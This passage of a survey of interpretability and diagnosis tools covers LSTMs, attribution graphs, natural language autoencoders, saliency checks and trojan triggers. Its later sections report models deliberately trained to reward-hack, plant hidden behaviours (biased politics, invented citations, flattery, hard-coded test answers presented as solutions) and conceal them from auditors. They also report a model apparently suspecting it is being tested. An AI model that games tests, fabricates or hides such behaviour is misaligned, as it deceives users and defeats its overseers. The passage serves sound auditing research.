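The on/off rule discards a lot of information. It treats a unit at 0.59 as off, and does the same for a unit with a strongly negative value, although a negative value can affect the prediction as much as a positive one.

### What the matches have in common

Strobelt and colleagues first tried LSTMVis on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which each digit equals the number of brackets open around it. When they selected a passage at the fourth level of nesting, LSTMVis found other passages at that level. The test had a known answer, because a network can't predict the digits without keeping count of the open brackets.

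They then trained an LSTM with two layers and 650 hidden units to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, though they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases. Nobody had taught the network grammar, so this suggested it had learned to tell the two kinds of phrase apart on its own.

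A few dozen matches can mislead, and Strobelt and colleagues say that "the tool itself cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis". They checked this one outside the tool by recording which units were on for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the text, then plotting the patterns in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase fell into separate regions. This confirms that the hidden state contains the distinction, but the network might not use it to make its predictions.

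A biologist also used LSTMVis to find faults in a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer was using very few of its units and that another had artefacts from a badly aligned earlier layer. These observations helped him design his next experiments, but the paper gives no numbers from before and after a change.

RNNVis, which is on the 2019 list, starts with an overview of the network, so the user doesn't have to think of a phrase first. The LSTMVis team had tried overviews of their own and found that these revealed few patterns in large data sets. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes how RNNVis computes each unit's expected response to each word, then jointly groups units and words. If units 3 and 8 both respond strongly to "good" and "great", the two units form one group and the two words another, with a link between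 them. The interface draws unit groups as "memory chips" and word groups as word clouds. However, an average response to a word hides the effect of context, which is mainly what a hidden state is meant to capture. Neither tool's groupings show whether a unit affects the output.

### Finding the faulty stage of a translation model

Two years after LSTMVis, *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) added a way to test a guess. It works on models that turn one sequence into another, such as a German sentence into an English one. In the paper's main example, a model should have translated a German sentence as "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." It produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out *dunkel* ("dark").

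The model works in five stages, which the analyst checks in order. The first two stages produce hidden states, which she can't read directly. The tool therefore compares each hidden state with stored states from 50,000 training sentences and shows her the sentences with the 20 closest states.

| Stage | What it does | What the analyst finds |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Turns the German words into hidden states | The closest states to *dunkel* mostly come from similar uses of the word |
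| Decoder | Keeps a hidden state for the English words so far | The closest states after "gets" often lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness" |
| Attention | Picks the German words that matter for the next English word | A strong link to *dunkel* in the right place |
| Prediction | Gives each possible next word a probability | "to" is slightly more probable than "dark" |
| Search | Builds a whole sentence from these probabilities | It never considers "dark" |

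The last stage is a beam search. Choosing the most probable word every time can lead to a bad sentence, so the search keeps only the *K* most probable partial sentences at each step. Suppose *K* is 2 and the search holds A, with probability 0.5, and B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation of B has probability 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Continuing A with "to" gives 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, and continuing it with "dark" gives 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19, so the search drops "dark". But if the rest of the sentence has probability 0.9 after "dark", 0.3 after "to" and 0.5 after B's continuation, the final probabilities are 0.171 for "dark", 0.06 for "to" and 0.12 for B. The search has dropped the most probable sentence, which it would have found with *K* = 3.

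The analyst then clicks on "dark", which forces the search to use it, and the model completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was probably too narrow. The experiment shows that nothing after this point prevents a correct translation, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the prediction stage, because forcing the right word would also have helped if the model had wrongly preferred "to" by a wide margin. Running the search again with a larger *K* would distinguish the two causes. If the search still didn't choose "dark", the model must have given the wrong sentence a higher probability overall, and the fault would lie in the probabilities.

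Forcing a word fixes only one answer, so Strobelt and colleagues call it a "case-specific fix" and suggest that the analyst add the case to a list of known bugs and "later consider a global fix". In another of their examples, a poorly trained model repeats "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The tool's picture of the hidden states shows a loop because the decoder returns to almost the same state after each repetition. Forcing a different word breaks the loop in that sentence, but preventing such loops in general remains a research question.

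The user can also overwrite the attention weights, for instance when a model that converts dates splits its attention between two digits of the year. Users can replace words in the input too. Changing "March" to "May" changed the predicted month from 3 to 5, and the encoder's states were similar except around the letters that differ. In another experiment, varying single words in a summary produced versions of five to thirteen words, which led the team to add controls for length and word choice to the underlying translation software. Every user of the software could use these controls, although they came from exploring alternatives and did not correct a diagnosed error.

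### Why an active unit may not be a cause

The analyst could force "dark" because a word in the output has an obvious meaning and an obvious alternative, but a hidden unit has neither. If a unit is always active when a model makes a certain mistake, it may be causing the mistake or only reflecting the cause.

Suppose a network labels reviews, and it outputs "negative" if the score *s* is at least 0.5. Two hidden units, *a* and *b*, both take the value 1 when the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The output layer computes

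*s* = 0.8 *a* + 0 · *b*

The network wrongly labels "not bad at all" as negative. In LSTMVis the two units would look identical, and both would match every similar error. But setting *b* to 0 leaves the score at 0.8, while setting *a* to 0 lowers it to 0 and corrects the label. In general, the effect of unit *j* on input *x* is

effect = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*; *h*ⱼ = *c*)

where *c* is the value that the experimenter gives to the unit while the rest of the network runs as usual. This is an intervention, and it separates units that contribute to the output from units that are merely correlated with it.

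A unit can be part of the cause even if removing it has no effect. If the network computed *s* = 0.8 max(*a*, *b*), switching off either unit alone would change nothing, because the other would supply the maximum. The choice of *c* also matters. Zero may be an abnormal value for a unit that is usually near 0.6, so experimenters sometimes use the unit's average value or its value on another input. A large enough disturbance will change almost any output, so the experimenter should compare the result with the effect of changing the same number of randomly chosen units.

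A unit confirmed to cause an error isn't necessarily defective. Unit *a* also makes the network correctly label "not good" as negative, so switching it off permanently would cause a new error.

### Monitor and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Modern language models have far more units than an LSTM from 2016, too many for anyone to inspect one at a time. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained a second language model, with 8 billion parameters, to describe them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released its descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's.

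These descriptions are the basis for Monitor, an interface that lets users see which neurons are active during a conversation and raise or lower their activity by naming a concept. Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes using Monitor to investigate a well-known mistake, in which language models often claim that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. Among the active neurons, Transluce's researchers found some that they associated with Bible verses and others with the attacks of September 11. These associations may explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and September 11 comes after September 8. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model could give the right answer.

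Changing the neurons changed the answer, which is better evidence than a list of active neurons. But a neuron's label only summarises the texts that activate it most, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppressing a "Bible" neuron may also remove something else that contributed to the error.

To show that suppression corrects a class of inputs, one would need to test many pairs of decimals, including pairs the model already orders correctly. The test should also include questions about verses, dates and software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8, since a permanent change might break these. Monitor alters the neurons' activity only while the model is running in the interface. The weights don't change, so the released model keeps making the mistake. Permanently editing the weights is a separate kind of experiment.

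### An attribution graph of a false citation

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that tries to show how a model's internal components affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because a single neuron often has several functions, the method first trains a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. These features are internal components, unlike input features such as age or glucose. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept.

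For a given prompt, the method then draws an attribution graph. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. The researchers remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and manually group features with similar meanings. Because the replacement model is not an exact copy of the original, the graph also includes uninterpretable error nodes that represent the difference between the two models.

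In one case study, the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. The team wanted to know why it didn't do the same for Karpathy.

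Their explanation begins with simpler questions about athletes. By default, any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which lead the model to apologize. A second group, of "known answer" features, responds to familiar names and suppresses the first. Michael Jordan's name activates the "known answer" features, so the model answers "basketball", but the invented name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines.

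The researchers tested this in the real model. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Several of the same features were weakly active for Karpathy, presumably because the name was familiar, although the model didn't have a correct answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper.

The table uses invented values to show how the mechanism might work if simplified to one number, *k*, the activity of the "known answer" features. The "can't answer" activity is 1 − 1.5*k*, with a minimum of 0, and the model declines if this is at least 0.5. The last column shows what happens if someone halves *k* for every question.

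| Question about | *k* | "Can't answer" | Result | With *k* halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 1.0 | Declines | 1.0, declines |
| Karpathy | 0.4 | 0.4 | False answer | 0.7, declines |
| A lesser-known athlete | 0.6 | 0.1 | Right answer | 0.55, declines |
| Jordan | 0.8 | 0 | Right answer | 0.4, right answer |

Halving *k* prevents the false citation but also loses a correct answer. The actual experiments suggest a similar loss. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty about a question it could answer.

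The intervention therefore changed one answer from a false citation to a refusal, but it didn't supply a paper that Karpathy had written. Lindsey and colleagues don't present it as a general correction for false citations or as a change to the deployed model. Training the model to distinguish recognising a name from knowing an answer would address the diagnosed cause more directly.

Contrary to the explanation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their procedure holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so some of the effects it shows between features are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's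 final output.

The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit based on the method would have a significant chance of missing the important computation.

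Their account also supports the original idea behind visual analytics. They found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive interface for tracing paths and grouping features. With one, a trained researcher could often see the main mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one or two hours, although testing it could take longer.

### Reading internal states in words

Anthropic has since looked for internal states that are easier to read. In 2026 it described what it calls the J-space, a small and changing set of internal patterns that correspond to words the model has not written. For example, the model can use an active "France" pattern to answer questions about the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that these patterns affect performance on some tasks even though they are smaller in magnitude than other internal patterns. As with the sheepdog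 photograph in AEVis, the strongest activity is not always the most important. When Anthropic's researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. These experiments identify what the patterns do but don't correct an error.

The most useful work of 2026 for diagnosis is the natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the motive: earlier tools, such as attribution graphs, have outputs that are still complex and need interpretation. The new method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models that work as a pair. The verbalizer receives the activations *h* from one layer of the model under study and writes a short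 text *z*. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average error

*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which one can recover the activations must contain much of their information. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If the activations typically lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

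The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle learn a code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on summaries of the text that led to the activations, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

### Changing a rhyme and finding bad training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had begun the second, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the text back into activations. They then added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activations at that point:

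*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was large enough, the most common endings of the second line were "mouse" and "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. This result is good evidence that the part of the activations described as a plan for "rabbit" influenced the rhyme. There was no error to fix, and the edit affected one poem.

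In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6, still in training, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker because of faint and misleading cues. One prompt that led to a Russian answer mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so that word was not essential. They examined five conversations, each with a different language, and found that the explanations referred to that language well before the model used it.

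This led the team to look at the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with answers still in the original language. These pairs are a convincing cause, because a translated prompt probably keeps some traces of its original language, and a model trained on such pairs would learn to detect them and answer in that language. This is the same kind of fault as the carmaker's batch of wrongly labelled frames.

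This diagnosis is the easiest in this section to act on. Correcting the pairs and retraining should help with every affected language, including ones the researchers never examined, whereas suppressing a "Russian" pattern would at best have helped with Russian. The explanations themselves did not change the model. To confirm a repair, one would compare how often the model switches languages on new English prompts before and after the correction, and check that it still answers in Russian when a user writes in Russian.

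### How far to trust the explanations

The explanations often contain false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes. They also check their findings with other methods, as they did with the rhyme and the training data.

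Some explanations describe the model as suspecting that it is being tested. Nobody can directly observe whether the model represents its situation that way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these explanations differently, by changing the inputs. The explanations were more common for test conversations than for real ones, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This shows that the explanations respond to the right kind of change, but not that any single one is correct. The researchers also had automated investigators use the method to look for the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, an audit in which the right answer is known.

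Later studies have questioned whether good reconstruction is evidence of truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing them and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. It finds that the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a claim whose content is false, so a large drop in quality is not enough to show that the claim is accurate.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the problem with 40 conversations. It compares each true account of an activation with eight others, using a score based on reconstruction. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with accounts of different activations. When the alternatives were fluent accounts in which one, two or four claims had been made false, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this to the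 training objective, which rewards a text for distinguishing one activation from others, not for getting the details right. Someone diagnosing a fault can therefore get an explanation that reliably belongs to the right moment in a conversation but gives the wrong reason for what happened there.

Explanations can also leave things out. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models with a planted secret word, such as "snow" or "moon". In six of them, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given activations from an early layer than from layer 24. An investigator who read only layer 24 might have concluded that the model had no secret. A new version that reads 28 layers at once was more sensitive to these words. It was also better at detecting a concept that the researchers had inserted at layer 12. This did not surprise them, because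 the older version never received that layer in normal use.

Secret words and inserted concepts are convenient because the experimenters know what is there, which they don't for ordinary activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares autoencoders that start from plausible descriptions with ones that start from implausible descriptions, such as a description of dogs for a baking recipe. It avoids calling these descriptions "true" or "false" because there is no independent record of the model's computation to compare them with.

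## Testing diagnoses on models with planted faults

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong, as the AEVis expert's two different accounts of the same panda picture suggest.

People tend to trust a picture if it highlights what they expected to see, and a program can produce such a picture without using any information about the model. An edge detector, for example, marks the sharp transitions between light and dark in an image. In a photograph of a bird, it highlights the bird's outline, and a person who knows that the model classified the photograph as a bird can easily mistake this for an explanation of the classification.

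One way to test a diagnostic tool is to plant a fault in a model. The experimenters then know the right diagnosis in advance and can count how often the tool leads people to it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the carmaker's developers train 100 road classifiers. For 50 of them, they paste a small sticker into the corner of every training frame labelled "clear", so that the classifiers learn to output "clear" when the sticker is present. They train the other 50 on unaltered frames. An analyst who doesn't know which classifiers were trained with the sticker then examines each one with a diagnosis tool.

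| | Analyst reports the sticker | Analyst doesn't report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier learned the sticker** | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| **Classifier never saw the sticker** | 15 false alarms | 35 correct |

Her hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and her false alarm rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The hit rate means little by itself, since she could reach 100% by reporting the sticker every time. False alarms matter even more if the fault is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 classifiers had learned the sticker, the same rates would give 40 hits and 285 false alarms, so only 12% of her reports would be right.

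The analyst has to name the correct fault. If a classifier learned to rely on the sticker and she blames its errors on birds, she has missed the planted fault, even though she was right that the classifier is faulty. If birds don't affect the classifier's predictions, her report is also a false alarm.

### Destroying what a network has learned

The most drastic fault is to erase a network's training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this to test saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn as images. They used two tests:

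1. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large collection of photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original.
2. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained smaller networks on them until the networks had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

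A map that stays the same in the first test doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone debug the network. If it stays the same in the second, it doesn't depend on the relation between images and labels. For example, if a method gives the same explanation for a diagnosis from a CT scan after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it never explained why the scan led to that diagnosis.

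| Method | How it scores the image | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Sensitivity to the last convolutional layer, which gives rough regions | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Sensitivity combined with the pixel's value | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Sensitivity with negative values discarded on the way back through the network | The map hardly changes |

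The third row shows how a map can mislead. For example, four pixels might have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the last two belong to a white digit on a black background. If the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4), multiplying it by the input gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.4). A random network might have the gradient (−0.1, 0.6, −0.7, 0.2), which gives (0, 0, −0.7, 0.2). Both maps show the digit because the multiplication sets the background to zero, whatever the network has learned. For these methods, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs. A person looking at the maps could easily overlook the difference.

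Later studies mostly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods, some without the final multiplication by the input, and found that every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responds to random weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed gradient × input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the network has learned random labels. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer type of image classifier.

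However, passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model's weights and still point to the wrong part of the image. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), even the simplest explanation method should pass.

### Faults in the data, the weights and the inputs

Developers rarely have to diagnose a network with random weights, because its low accuracy reveals the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted more realistic faults and tested 15 attribution methods on them. For the faults in the training data, they used a small network that distinguishes birds from dogs.

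| Fault | How the team planted it | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most of the weight on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Nearly the same maps as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | Reset a photograph classifier's layers, starting from the top | No change for guided backpropagation and similar methods |
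| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, animals or photographs | Often similar to the maps from a network trained on clothes |

The network clearly learned the first fault, since it classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. The team scored the maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a map of the background weighted by each method's own output for the empty background. This weighting favours the method. Against a plain map that gives all the weight to the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the two with the highest weighted scores fell below 0.08. The evidence that the methods detected the fault is therefore good for most of them, but weaker than the higher scores suggest.

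The maps did not help detect wrong labels. For a mislabelled training image, a network trained on the wrong label and one trained on the right label produced maps with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, did better in a small trial. With them, the team had to check an average of only 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled example.

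For the clothes, the maps looked alike but ranked the pixels differently. With the gradient method, maps from the clothes network and the digit network had a similarity of 0.70 but a pixel rank correlation of 0.001.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and its attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. The table gives their median ratings.

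| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.)

The participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar inputs because the predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. When the model relied on a spurious background, most said that the map had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model. A map would be most valuable for this fault, because a model that relies on the background can be right about every photograph with the usual background. Adebayo and colleagues point out that most people can recognise a dog, and that participants might use the maps more in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

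### Spurious correlations that the user doesn't know about

The experimenters in the 2020 tests knew what to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who checks a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, and nobody has told her to look for tags.

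The team planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network estimating age could use it as a shortcut. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to this class, added the tag, and counted how many changed to the class:

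spurious score = *P*(the network predicts the class with the tag, given that it doesn't without the tag)

If 180 of 200 images changed, the score would be 0.9. The team called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal.

They then compared maps from the two kinds of network, again using structural similarity. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

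| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, image with a tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal network, image without a tag: similarity to each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network, image with a tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

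The first row measures hits. When an image has a tag, the map highlights it fairly well. The third row measures false alarms, and its values are not much lower, so a map can also highlight a tag that the network ignores, perhaps because the tag has sharp edges. For the dog photographs, the gradient method had a higher value for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't tell whether the network uses it.

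The second row represents the engineer who has only images without tags. A high value means she would probably miss the fault, because the faulty network's maps look normal. Guided backpropagation clearly has a high value, but the other methods have low values, so their maps do differ from a normal network's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods don't reveal the unknown tag. That is reasonable for the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison and couldn't infer from a difference between two maps that a tag was the cause. But the values alone don't prove the conclusion, because two normal networks could also produce different maps, and the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

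All the attribution methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the team knew about it. The team also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for them.

Finally, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. The team warned some of them about possible spurious signals, and a control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings.

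| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were more hesitant about the spurious model than the control group was, but they didn't reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

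Other research supports part of this conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for signals people can't see, and a study of text by Bastings and colleagues in which success depended on the task and the signal. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more general claim, arguing that some explanations may detect a spurious correlation the user doesn't know about. It proposes a measure that also compares spurious and normal models and applies to every type of explanation.

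### Image classifiers with implanted triggers

An attribution method can only highlight something in an image the user already has. Developers may have no image that contains the cause of a future failure, so some tools generate new images that provoke a particular output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on classifiers with implanted triggers, known as trojans.

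They planted 12 triggers by altering a small share of the training images:

- Four were patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles, such as giving the whole picture the texture of elephant skin, which leads to "ice cream".
- Four were ordinary objects. For these, the team only changed labels, so that the network learned to call any picture containing a fork a cicada.

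The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of new images, and the objects worked on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

The team first tested 16 attribution methods on the easiest case, images that already contained the patch. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position, and most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

They then tested nine methods of generating pictures of each trigger. 100 people tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. The best methods came from research on adversarial examples, but no method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked when the trigger was a style. Showing all the pictures together gave the best result, though not by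 a statistically significant margin.

These methods had the harder task because they received no image containing the trigger. But multiple choice made the participants' task easier than diagnosing a real fault, where a developer doesn't have a list of eight candidates.

### Narrower uses of attribution methods

The researchers who reported these failures still see uses for attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues recommend them for confirming a suspicion about a visible signal, provided the user has images that contain the signal and computes the map for the class it is supposed to favour. Casper and colleagues accept that they can help people study how a model handles individual examples. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2018 that a map that ignores the weights may still contain some information about the network's architecture.

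An attribution map can help the engineer confirm a suspicion, but a normal network's map may also highlight the tag, so she needs a further check. She could add the tag to some images and count how many predictions change, which is how the team calculated the spurious score and doesn't require a map. A map is more useful when she can't easily add or remove the suspected cause, such as the type of scanner that took the X-ray.

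*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a fairer way to judge an explanation, by what its users can do with it. In one design, users examine a model with a planted fault and suggest changes to its features or correct its explanations. The experimenters then retrain the model and compare its test performance before and after. In another, the experimenters flip some training labels, then measure how many the users find and how much the model improves with the corrected labels. The studies of 2018 to 2023 stopped before measuring whether a corrected model improved, so they tested diagnosis but not what developers could do with a diagnosis.

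### Auditing language models

A language model's fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, so researchers now plant whole behaviours. They train a model to behave badly in a specific way and to hide it, then ask auditors to find the behaviour without telling them what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking and to conceal it. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Some techniques from the 2025 study are now common. One makes the model write the user's next message, and another asks it to continue plain text outside the format of a conversation. Under these conditions, a model may reveal things that it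 has learned to hide as an assistant.

Four teams and one planted objective are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Other researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a much larger scale.

### AuditBench

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another invents citations about AI safety. A third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

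The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe an assistant doing so. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. One method only provides good examples to imitate, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalises confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession, there are 56 models.

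The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). In most tests it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools.

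| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in many scenarios | 30.9% |
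| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. The helper made a large difference because it tried many varied prompts, while agents without it often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where agents had a tool for continuing plain text but no helper, they never used the tool.

Tools that use the model's activations helped with some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stricter training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best was only 2.1 points better.

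Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right diagnosis. When given an impossible programming problem, one model writes code that contains the expected test results and presents it as a full solution. A sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into recognisable features, revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. In other audits, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these.

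In a more successful case, a model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Agents with chat alone found this in 1 of 16 audits. With the sparse autoencoder, they noticed features for regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found it in 8 of 16. The autoencoder was not essential, since agents succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with two of the tools that used a helper model.

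These success rates measure hits and misses but not false alarms. An agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and it never has to conclude that a model is sound, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour. The base model also has quirks of its own, so a guess that counts as wrong may describe a real fault that nobody planted.

### From planted faults to natural ones

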